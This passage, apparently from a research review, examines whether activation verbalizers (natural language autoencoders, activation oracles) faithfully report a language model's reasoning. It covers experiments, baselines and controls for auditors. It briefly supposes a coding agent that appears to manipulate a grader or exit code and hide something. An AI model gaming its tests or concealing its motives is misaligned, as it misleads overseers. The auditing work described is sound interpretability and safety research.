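Denamganaï used the reconstructor for a different test, which compared competing explanations of the same activation. The test used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations with chatbots. The verbalizer explained one activation from near the end of each conversation. The reconstructor then turned this explanation and up to eight alternatives into vectors. An explanation won a comparison if its vector was closer in direction to the real activation.

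In the first version, the alternatives were explanations of other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons.

In the second, a language model changed one claim in the right explanation and left almost everything else alone. For example, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in an explanation that made nine claims. Many edits only swapped in a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits", and a judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the edits. The original explanation won 60.2% of comparisons against edits with a confirmed change of meaning, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with chance.

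The second version is much harder because altering one claim barely changes the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation. Substituting the explanation of another conversation moved the reconstruction 23.86 degrees further from the real activation on average, while altering one claim moved it only 0.06 degrees further. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact moved it 1.78 degrees further, which is more than the false claim did.

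The test favours the tool by comparing the reconstructor's output with the real activation, which a human reader of explanations can't use. But the test may also be too harsh, because Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true and checks only that the rival's new content is absent from the conversation. Given how often Lek and colleagues found unsupported claims in a released NLA for the same model, some of the comparisons were probably between two false claims. Those comparisons have no correct winner and would pull the result towards 50%. There is also some sign of a weak preference for the truth, since the original won only 48% to 51% of the time against random word swaps of similar size.

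The experiment covers only one NLA and only its claims about the input. Denamganaï did not include a reader who had the transcript, but such a reader should do well, because each rival contained something that was not in the conversation.

### Rewarding accuracy during training

If reconstruction doesn't make a verbalizer accurate, researchers can reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing did so with the judge described earlier. They added its score s, from 1 to 9, to the usual reward:

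reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4, with β = 0.0213

A score of 9 adds 0.0213, a score of 5 adds nothing and a score of 1 subtracts 0.0213. These small amounts can matter because the explanations of one activation often differ little in reconstruction error. Bazzani and Mossing chose β so that the judge's score would account for about half of the variation in the reward.

They first trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations without this term and then for 50 more with it. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. They kept the supervision brief because an earlier attempt to use it throughout training had reduced false claims mainly by making explanations vaguer. For example, the ordinary NLA had named two wrong universities when describing the announcement from the Korean language programme. The NLA supervised throughout training instead described an academic event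 about Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting", a phrase that is not wrong but does not name a university.

The judge's instructions are meant to prevent this by giving almost no credit for empty statements, but they still penalize wrong details heavily. Suppose a correct name earns one point and a wrong name loses two. Naming the university then raises the expected score only if the verbalizer is right more than two thirds of the time, because at that rate the expected gain (2/3 × 1) equals the expected loss (1/3 × 2). A verbalizer that is right less often scores better by staying general. With only 50 iterations of supervision, a judge's vagueness score rose from 3.2 to 3.6, which Bazzani and Mossing found acceptable.

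Activation oracles also give vague answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names vagueness and hallucination as two faults to fix, since a generic answer can't be wrong but doesn't help the person who asked. The paper attributes the problem partly to low-quality questions and answers in the LatentQA training data. An auditor who compares two tools by error rate should also count the specific, correct claims each one makes, because the vaguer tool may have the lower error rate.

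Bazzani and Mossing also tested explanations by adding a vector for a concept to the target model's activations and checking whether the explanation mentioned the concept. Explanations did so less often after the supervised phase, which is another drawback of the supervision. They don't say why, but the judge's reward may be responsible. The judge penalises statements about the text that it doesn't support, and an injected concept is present in the activation but not in the text. The same penalty could discourage a statement like "the text opens with Russian", which was false of the prompt but helped investigators find a real fault in the model.

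The rubric neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state. A supervised NLA may therefore put accurate statements about the prompt next to unchecked statements about the model's intentions, making the unchecked statements seem more credible than they should.

Dingeto tried two ways to make explanations more accurate. He sampled five explanations of each activation and had a judge pick the most truthful, but the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, apparently because the verbalizer rarely produced a truthful explanation. He also rewarded the verbalizer for claims that the reconstructor relied on. The reward went up, but mostly because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences. When he tested individual claims, the reconstructor relied on no more of them than before.

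Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to recover the source text from an activation. The model wrote eight attempts at each text, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that preserved the gist, the details, and the exact names and numbers. It beat the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about the gist and 9.3 on questions about details. It also invented patients' names far less often in clinical summaries. But the version with the largest gain on gist often repeated itself. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. Auditors also want a verbalizer to make claims about the model's reasoning, and a reconstructed prompt contains none.

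Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. A standard reconstructor must give one best guess, and some true information doesn't improve that guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. That rules out two of the four possibilities, but the remaining two average to zero, so any guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the explanation. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for including this information, even though it is true and useful.

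Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now settles the matter and earns a reward. The judge for factual accuracy plays no part in this training, yet assertion risk was lower on all three models:

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained with the standard method | Flow-NLA |
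|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful for predicting properties of the text, but most of the claims the judge assessed were still unsupported or contradicted.

### What the checks are good for

Checking claims about the prompt is a good way to find out whether the tool is working at all. Several steps in setting up an NLA can go wrong without an error message, and the text may still be smooth and confident. For example, the released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B uses a vector that standard software stores at position 21, because position 0 holds the embeddings. Taking the vector at position 20 gives the verbalizer activations from the wrong layer. The constant that multiplies the activation before it enters the verbalizer also affects the output.

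Before an audit, it makes sense to run the NLA on a few dozen ordinary texts. A working NLA should get most themes right, and each explanation should be easy to match to its own text among unrelated ones. If the NLA fails this check, the auditor should repair the set-up before reading any explanation of the suspicious transcript. A smaller fault, such as reading activations one layer away from the intended one, might only lower the scores slightly, so it helps to compare them with published scores for the same NLA. If the target model is trained further, repeating the check would show whether the NLA still fits it.

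The findings about themes and repetition can help an auditor decide what to investigate first. Reading ten neighbouring positions takes about 5,000 tokens of output, which is less compute than most experiments on the model need. In the invented coding agent example, suppose that seven of the ten explanations before the edit mention a grader and one mentions hiding something. The grader is the better lead, although the evidence for trusting repetition comes only from claims about text. The mention of hiding would matter more if it were true, so it may still deserve a quick test.

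## Why a correct account of the prompt does not vouch for the account of the reasoning

Suppose the explanations of the coding agent's activations pass every check on the prompt. They describe the broken date parser and the instruction about the tests correctly, and they contain no made-up file names. This gives an auditor only weak grounds for trusting the claim about the exit code, because a verbalizer can recover the prompt from an activation and then generate an account of the reasoning that has no basis in the activation.

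### Readers and guessers

A verbalizer's account of the model's reasoning may depend on traces of that reasoning in the activation. But the verbalizer could also recover the gist of the prompt and then write what a model would probably think on receiving such a prompt. This is feasible because other tools can reconstruct prompts from activations, and any good language model can guess the rest. For example, if an activation encodes a failed test run and an impatient user, the verbalizer can guess from these that the agent wants the tests to pass.

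*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a similar ambiguity. In its scenario, one AI system predicts what a camera will record, and it may have information that the recording doesn't show, such as that somebody has tampered with the camera. Researchers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what happened. The reporter could correctly answer every question that people can grade either by translating the predictor's information or by working out what a person watching the video would believe.

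Changing the training to exclude the second reporter is difficult. One idea is to penalise reporters that also help with other tasks that involve predicting people. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which simulating a person is much simpler than translating. A simulator could then be scrambled so that it is useless for those other tasks and still be simpler than an honest translator.

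A short calculation shows how far a good record on the prompt should reassure an auditor. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of tool | Probability before any check | Share of input claims that are true | Share of reasoning claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guesser | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Broken | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Before any check, a claim about the model's reasoning is true with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46. The auditor now checks ten claims about the input and finds that eight are true. A reader would produce this result with probability 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.30, where 45 is the number of ways to choose eight claims out of ten. A guesser would produce it with exactly the same probability, and a broken tool with a probability below 0.0001. The check all but rules out a broken tool and leaves the reader and the guesser at 0.5 each,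 so the probability that a claim about reasoning is true becomes:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Checking a thousand more claims about the prompt could not raise this figure, because an explainer that guesses the model's reasoning is as likely to produce each result as one that reads the reasoning from the activations.

A bad result is much more informative. If only two of the ten claims about the prompt had been true, the tool would almost certainly be broken, and the figure would fall to 0.10. A single confirmed claim about reasoning would raise the figure from 0.55 to 0.66, more than any number of confirmed claims about the prompt could. Eight confirmed claims about reasoning out of ten would raise it to 0.80.

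The ceiling of 0.55 depends on how easy the reasoning is to guess. When a user asks for trademark advice, a guess that the model is thinking about trademark law will usually be right. If 0.7 of such guesses were right, the ceiling would be 0.75. For hidden motives, only 0.1 of guesses might be right, and the ceiling would be 0.45. Checks on the prompt therefore offer the least reassurance about claims of hidden motives, which matter most in an audit.

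The calculation also assumes that readers and guessers describe the prompt equally well. A guesser might describe it better if it says less about anything else. If the guesser's input accuracy were 0.9, eight true claims out of ten would leave the figure at 0.60, but nine out of ten would lower it to 0.50. A real verbalizer may also read some states and guess at others, even within one sentence, so one confirmed claim about reasoning would be weaker evidence for the next.

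### Identifying a state and saying what it does

An NLA's explanation must also allow the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a guesser could still pass this test. Their example is an explanation with two clauses, the first that a state fires on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

A claim about the prompt is an identifying clause, which the reconstructor uses to work out which activation to aim for. A claim about the model's reasoning is a characterizing clause, which describes what the activation does. If the identifying clause already locates the activation, deleting the characterizing clause doesn't lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false one, such as a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words move the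 reconstructed vector.

Reconstruction measures only whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to recover the activation. An explanation can pass this test without being faithful in Šekrst and Geld's sense, where faithful means that the role it gives a state is the role the state plays in producing the output.

An earlier Anthropic experiment illustrates the difference. Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model evidently used Texas as an intermediate step. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. Only the first phrase hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but an idealised reconstructor that recovered only Texas would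 score the two phrases equally.

Part of the reason is that a claim about the reasoning may add no information beyond the claims about the prompt. The network's later layers determine what an activation does, and those layers are the same for every activation. If apologetic vocabulary always led the model to soften bad news, the reconstructor could infer the softening from the vocabulary, and mentioning it would add nothing.

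An explanation can still identify the right activation almost as often when it makes false statements about the text, even though anyone could check them. Denamganaï altered claims in explanations and used the altered versions to pick the right activation out of 40. This worked 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals. Dingeto had an adversary edit explanations so that they made false claims but kept a high reconstruction score. The editing removed about 87% of the score penalty that the false claims would otherwise have caused.

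Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the claim-deletion results. Reconstruction depended most on true claims, then on related false ones, then on unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject. They add that a real pressure towards accuracy should have made false claims rarer during training.

Šekrst and Geld accept that editing an explanation, for example from "rabbit" to "mouse", can produce a vector that changes what the model writes. They reply to this objection that the new word only picks out a different region of activation space, which does not show whether the state there plays the role the word suggests.

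The argument is convincing about motives but less so about other claims an explanation might make about the model. The "sorry" example is a limiting case, in which the characterizing clause adds no information. In practice, a model reading someone else's apology and a model about to write its own probably have different activations, so a clause that distinguishes the two would improve the reconstruction. But the improvement would be about the same if the clause also included the claim that the model was apologising out of fear of a bad rating.

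A clause about the model can be identifying rather than characterizing. For example, "The model represents the user as Russian" helps to identify the activation if that representation is there. So reconstruction can favour true claims about what an activation encodes, especially when the prompt doesn't make them predictable. It has much less influence on claims about why the model acted.

### Imagined thoughts in the training data

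In an NLA, the verbalizer learns to write about a model's expectations and intentions largely from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for this stage "deliberately leads the witness". For each text, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine the internal processing of a language model reading it, rather than summarize it, and to focus on what that model must be "thinking about" where the text ends.

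One of the texts, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off mid-word at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5's list of features included the need to complete the dynasty's name and the likelihood that the account of a cabinet meeting would contain direct quotations. These suggestions are sensible, but Opus 4.5 made them from the text alone, without access to the activation that the researchers paired with its answer.

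The verbalizer then learned to produce such answers from activations. At this stage, the best way to match Opus 4.5's answer is to recover the text and guess what Opus 4.5 would have imagined from it. Any ability to read the target model's own reasoning would have to come from the reinforcement learning that follows, or from what the verbalizer could already do as a copy of that model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted the warm start to resemble the verbalizer's eventual task, and they acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. To limit them, they used mostly ordinary documents and few chat transcripts, which gave Opus 4.5 fewer chances to speculate about an assistant's motives. They did not study the effect carefully. The warm start therefore also contained few examples of the situations auditors care about, such as an assistant deciding whether to follow an instruction.

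The same difficulty affects other tools. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) objects that most verbalizers that describe activations learn from labels written by people or language models, and that these labels amount to "a guess about what activations contain". It proposes training a generator to write text that, when the target model reads it, produces an activation similar to the one being explained. This method scores the text against the model's real activations, but a person must then work out what the generated texts have in common. It also does not explain the model's reasoning.

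Šekrst and Geld treat a machine's report about a state as evidence only if the state caused the report and the report is about that state. An explanation meets the first condition because the verbalizer produces it from the activation. It may not meet the second, because its wording also depends on the verbalizer's fixed prompt, Opus 4.5's summaries and the penalty that preserves their style. A phrase like "the model is weighing its options" could come from any of these.

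### Which planted content survives training

Reinforcement learning might remove anything the warm start introduced by mistake. Zhang and Turner tested this on NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, using the released training code but changing the instructions Claude was given for writing its guesses.

In one experiment, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Zhang and Turner chose this sentence because Qwen is very unlikely to hold that view. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its explanations. Fewer than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run, removed it completely.

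They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps only 0.6% did. At the end of the run, two in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them about a graduation at Carthage College, and neither showed affection for the city.

These results are reassuring about one kind of bias, since reinforcement learning would probably remove a slant that Claude gave to all its guesses. But it removed the sentence about Carthage because the sentence was the same for every activation, not because it was false. The sentence could not help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it used up space in explanations limited to 150 tokens. A true sentence that applied equally to every activation should disappear for the same reason.

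False claims that varied with the text survived reinforcement learning. In the NLA warm-started on implausible statements, the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%, yet the FVE reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

Part of the explanation may be that Claude almost always quoted the last words of a text correctly, even when instructed to confabulate. Those words seem to matter a great deal to the score. An NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A rougher follow-up experiment replaced the guesses with the last 64 tokens of each text, so the verbalizer learned to imitate the text instead of analysing it, and that NLA also reached 0.67. A verbalizer can therefore get nearly the full score without describing what the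 model is thinking, so the score does little to make such descriptions accurate when they do appear.

Claude would tend to write a guess such as "the model suspects a trap" about prompts that look like traps. If one prompt in eight looks like a trap, the phrase narrows the possible prompts to an eighth, which helps the reconstructor whether or not the target model suspects anything. We therefore can't expect training to remove this phrase just because it removes the Carthage sentence.

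The experiments were limited to one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents. The judge compared claims with the text, so the experiments did not measure whether any claim about reasoning was accurate. An experiment closer to an auditor's problem would plant a false claim about the model's mental state that depends on a visible feature of the prompt. For example, whenever the text is a recipe, Claude could write that the model is bored. If that claim still appeared after reinforcement learning, auditors would have good reason to distrust similar claims.

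### Reasons to expect more than guesswork

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give several reasons to think that an NLA does more than guess. One is that its explanations have fewer than 500 tokens, while many of the contexts are longer, so the verbalizer can't simply copy out the prompt. Describing the model's processing may then help reconstruction more than quoting the text.

This is a good argument against copying, but a guesser needs only a summary, and summaries are short. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reviews work by Anurin, who found that released NLAs act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor could use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, although performance fell by an amount equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The content that transfers probably describes the shared text more than anything specific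 to one model.

Limited space does favour reading the activations over guessing from the prompt when the model's state differs from what the prompt suggests. If the model represented Russian while processing an English message, mentioning Russian would improve the reconstruction, but someone guessing from a summary of the message wouldn't think to mention it. An auditor also most wants to find these unexpected states.

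Another reason is that the verbalizer receives only one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this with asking the target model a follow-up question about its own transcript. The target could combine clues it had not combined when it wrote its answer, and report a suspicion it didn't have at the time. They speculate that a verbalizer has less opportunity to do this.

That seems right, but a single vector may contain several clues, and the verbalizer is a full language model that could combine them itself, like the oracle that concludes a user is Irish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves worry that the verbalizer could describe structure that isn't in the activation.

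They also suggest that the verbalizer may be honest even when the target model is deceptive, because training rewards it for encoding the activation fully, not for giving a reassuring answer. This removes one reason its explanations might mislead, but they can still be guesses.

Šekrst and Geld reply by comparing verbalizers to people. If someone says that cilantro tastes like soap to them, listeners believe it, because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. If the same person adds that this is why they left the restaurant early, they are making a claim about causes, and the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people often get such claims wrong while sounding just as sure. No one has established that a verbalizer is reliable about what states do, however complete its encoding.

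Stronger evidence comes from keeping the text fixed and changing the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The verbalizers were trained only on the four original models, before this fine-tuning. They named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, and gave three different answers for the same text, one for each secret word. A tool that only recovered the text and based its answer on that would have given the same answer each time.

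A verbalizer that only guessed would be unlikely to produce this result, which shows that a verbalizer can detect a concept that fine-tuning has put into the activations. It doesn't show that a verbalizer can detect a motive, because the activation may contain the relevant concepts but not the reason the model acted on them.

### Is the input error rate a lower bound?

Šekrst and Geld propose that developers report the rate of false checkable claims, such as those about the prompt, next to the FVE. An auditor who has no error rate for claims about reasoning would then treat the reported rate as a lower bound on the prior probability that one of these uncheckable claims is wrong. If 40% of a verbalizer's claims about the prompt were false, an auditor would assume that at least 40% of its claims about reasoning were false too.

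They add that the figure is "at best a lower bound", because claims about processing are harder to verify and nothing guarantees that the two rates are equal. But claims that are harder to verify aren't necessarily false more often, and if the two rates can differ, the rate of false claims about reasoning could be lower as well as higher.

The warm start and the weak influence of reconstruction on characterizing clauses are reasons to expect a higher rate, but there are also reasons to expect a lower one. Dingeto's probes recovered few specific facts from activations, perhaps because the model had no further use for them at that point. An assessment that is guiding the model's next action is more likely to be present, so a verbalizer might describe the assessment correctly while inventing names. Denamganaï allows for this possibility, noting that claims about processing could be more accurate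 than claims about the transcript if the activation encodes intentions more distinctly than details of the input. Claims about the transcript, which he calls the easy case, are easy to check but not necessarily easy for a verbalizer to get right.

Results from Lek and colleagues also show that explanations can be useful despite a high input error rate. They asked a judge to predict, from an explanation alone, whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. With the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, whose assertion risk was 92.6%, the judge scored 82.7 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to the three outcomes. The released Llama-3.3-70B NLA had a lower assertion risk (76.4%), but the judge also scored lower (65.1). These results suggest that a tool's accuracy about the text is a poor guide to its value for other purposes. They don't measure how well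 explanations describe reasoning, because the two target models differ in many ways and a judge can often predict a refusal from the subject of the request.

The lower bound held in the earlier calculation only because none of the three tools was more accurate on reasoning than on the input. Suppose we add a fourth tool, a blurry reader, with an accuracy of 0.3 on the input and 0.7 on reasoning. Suppose also that the priors are 0.35 each for the reader and the guesser, and 0.15 each for the broken tool and the blurry reader. If three of ten input claims are true, the measured error rate is 70%, but the probability that a claim about reasoning is false is only 56%.

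It is also unclear which error rate to use as the lower bound for claims about reasoning. Zhang and Turner report that the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details, so the bound could be 36%, 72% or 76%. "The model suspects a trap" is as broad as a claim about a theme, but it is definite enough to be wrong in the way a claim about a detail can be.

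The input error rate is more useful as a warning. A tool that invents quotations from the prompt can write convincing falsehoods, and an auditor has no reason to assume that it stops doing so when it describes the model's reasoning. Denamganaï similarly argues that if an NLA fails where people can check it, they have no evidence that it will succeed where they can't. An auditor who needs a starting figure could use the error rate for themes, provided they record it in the audit as an assumption and not as a minimum.

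## Testing whether the explanation used anything beyond the prompt

A verbalizer that recovers the gist of the prompt and guesses the rest should do no better than a reader who can see the whole prompt. An auditor can test for this with a simple control, the transcript-only baseline. The auditor gives an ordinary language model the transcript up to the activation's token and the question the verbalizer is meant to answer, but no activations. If this model does as well as the verbalizer, the verbalizer's success is not evidence that it found anything beyond the text.

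A copy of the target model is a sensible first choice of reader. Most verbalizers also start as copies of the target, so the reader and the verbalizer begin with the same general knowledge. The reader should get the same number of attempts as the verbalizer and the same limit on answer length.

The tool and the reader should be compared question by question. Suppose the tool answers 57 of 100 questions correctly and the reader 50. If the tool alone is right on 12 questions and the reader alone on 5, only those 17 help show which is more accurate, because on the other 83 both are right or both are wrong. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 17 would be as likely to favor one as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. Seven extra correct answers would therefore be weak evidence that the tool is more accurate.

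Karvonen and colleagues report a small case in which Qwen3-8B wrote a description of the film *Her* with fourteen factual details, three of them wrong. An activation oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of those were real errors. But the baseline, asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own statements, worked about as well, so the researchers did not make error detection one of their main tests.

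### Retrieving facts with and without activations

Li and colleagues ran this control on six tasks that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. In each task, the target model reads a short text that mentions, say, a country, and the verbalizer has to supply a related fact, such as the country's currency. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The verbalizers were Patchscopes, which received a single activation, and a copy of Llama trained on LatentQA's questions and answers, which received the activations of every token. The transcript-only reader was an ordinary copy of Llama.

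The reader and the LatentQA verbalizer both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With a second model, Ministral-8B, the reader scored 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The scoring probably understates the reader's performance, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and chat models often take longer than that to give one. Patchscopes, by contrast, produced one answer for each of the verbalizer's layers and was marked correct if any of them was right.

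These results show that the tasks don't require activations. But the verbalizers weren't given the text, so they must have got their information about it from the activations. The second experiment tested whether activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama, the inverter, to write out the text that activations came from, using 8.8 million passages unrelated to the six tasks. When the inverter had the activations of every token, it recovered the texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the recovered text.

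| What the model must name | Patchscopes | LatentQA | Original text only | Text recovered from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
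| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

LatentQA beat the text-only reader by a statistically significant margin on each of the two questions about athletes. This advantage might come from information in the activations, or just from LatentQA's tendency to give short answers. On the other four tasks, a verbalizer that only recovered the text and answered from it could have matched LatentQA's score.

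An NLA usually reads one activation, and inverting a single activation is much harder. The best inverter, a small model called T5-Base, scored only 13 on BLEU. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a sentence about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. It kept the theme and the date but changed the name, a pattern researchers also see in NLA explanations. Llama still named the right currency from these reconstructions 44% of the time, compared with 31% for Patchscopes, although Patchscopes did much better on athletes.

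Inversion is also a useful control. In Zhao and colleagues' setup, the inverter isn't given the auditor's question, so a leading question can't influence the text it recovers.

The tasks in these two experiments were about facts that any capable reader of the text could supply, so the results don't show that verbalizers can only describe the prompt. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that activations can give a monitor an advantage only on claims the transcript leaves open, so a fair test of verbalizers needs questions about such claims.

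### Giving the target and the verbalizer different knowledge

For their third experiment, Li and colleagues therefore taught the target facts that the verbalizer had no way of knowing.

1. They invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game.
2. They made three versions of the data. In the first, the details fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, they shuffled the details among the people, and Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is made up, and Gravos Brixuna of Veloria plays zephyrball.
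3. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama on each version, and these copies became the targets. The verbalizers had no such training.
4. Each target read a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The researchers passed its activations to the verbalizers and asked for the person's country and favourites. A transcript-only reader got the sentence itself and the same questions.

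On the first version, the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, and the reader did so 36% of the time. On the shuffled version, the verbalizer's accuracy was 3%, about the same as the reader's 2%, so its higher score on the first version doesn't show that it had read the target's knowledge. On the made-up version, both verbalizers and the reader scored zero on all six questions, even though the target had learned these facts reasonably well. Given the start of a sentence about a made-up person, the target supplied the right country 86% of the time, and between 50% and 92% of the other details.

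The researchers then rescored the answers on the shuffled version, in which the target had learned, for example, that Mohammad Aziz came from France. The verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical country (Pakistan, for Aziz) 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. Evidently, the verbalizer had recovered the name from the activations and supplied the country on its own.

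So beating a transcript-only baseline isn't enough evidence either. The LatentQA verbalizer scored twice as high as the reader on the first version without reporting anything the target had learned. Li and colleagues think its training in giving short answers helped, since the reader often used up its 20 tokens before reaching an answer.

Patchscopes seemed to be an exception, with 24% on sports and 27% on board games in the shuffled version. But it had many attempts at each question, and there are few popular sports to guess from. A text-only model given the same number of attempts scored 19% on both.

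They also reversed the mismatch, training the verbalizer on facts about a larger made-up world of 200 people. They tested it on two targets, one that had learned the facts and an ordinary Llama that had never encountered them. Averaged over the six questions, the LatentQA verbalizer scored 24% with the first target and 27% with the second. If its answers had come from the target's knowledge, it would have scored zero with the second. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses from the list it had learned.

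The experiment was limited to small models and to questions about stored facts rather than reasoning. Processing "My name is Mohammad Aziz" also doesn't require the target model to retrieve a favourite drink. In the larger made-up world, a linear probe trained directly on the activations averaged only about 25%, so the activations may have lacked much of the information. This partly excuses the verbalizer's failure to give the right answer, but not its tendency to give confident wrong answers. An auditor who reads "Pakistan" cannot tell that it came from the verbalizer.

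Karvonen and colleagues responded to this work with a better-trained verbalizer. The original data were not public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 people. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for their activation oracle, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Often only three to five people shared a given answer, so guessing would be unlikely to reach 35%. The target models were also inconsistent, answering more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would give 50%. For some models, the oracle did better on the yes-or-no questions than the target did.

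These results suggest that the verbalizers in the earlier study failed partly because their training was too narrow. But the oracle still gets only 14% of these facts right, and it answers even when it has found nothing, so most of its answers are wrong.

### Controls for activation oracles

Later researchers ran further controls on the oracles released for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In one experiment, they picked roughly 2,300 points where the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. The researchers then gave an ordinary language model the preceding text and removed every case that this model could also answer, which left about 5%. The oracle therefore seems to have used some information beyond the text, but about half of its correct answers could have come from the text alone.

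Another control is to run the oracle without activations. Qwen models avoid some subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and the researchers hoped the oracle would reveal what the target left out about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the camps in Xinjiang. The oracle revealed censored facts, but it sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it already contained the same facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to state them. The test used only three prompts, but it shows how an auditor could mistake facts stored in the oracle for information read from the target's activations.

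A stricter control keeps the tokens the same and changes the state of the model. The researchers gave the target some problems with all the necessary information and others with a crucial number missing. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its working for both kinds of problem. The oracle received only the activations for these phrases and had to classify whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions of 53 of the 54 phrases. The target may not have detected that anything was missing, in which case the oracle had nothing to find. *Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a test with identical tokens in different contexts among its standard evaluations.

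Oracles can also pass this sort of control. The researchers weakly steered the target towards talking like a pirate, which left its text almost unchanged. A language model that read the text did not detect the shift, but the oracle did.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Li and colleagues rephrased the questions in their six tasks without changing the meaning. Average accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points for LatentQA and 1 for Patchscopes, but some rewordings lowered it far more on single tasks. Suggesting a wrong answer in the question had a worse effect than rewording it. In one example, the target model's prompt was about a New Zealand coin. When told that the currency must be the shekel, the LatentQA verbalizer replied, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." When given a more tentative suggestion that it was the forint, the verbalizer corrected the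 mistake and named the New Zealand dollar. If an auditor asks whether the model is hiding something, the question may influence a "yes" as much as the activation does.

Wording can also hide a signal. An oracle that strongly tends to answer "no" will look useless on yes-or-no questions, even if it is less confident in its "no" when the true answer is "yes". In one test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle's answers were right 50% of the time. But when researchers compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" in a pair of cases, one with flattery and one without, it ranked them correctly 83% of the time. Checking for such a bias is worthwhile before concluding that an oracle has failed.

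### When explanations beat the text

The best evidence on the other side comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They looked for information that helps a model predict the next word but that a chat assistant seldom has to state, and chose three examples:

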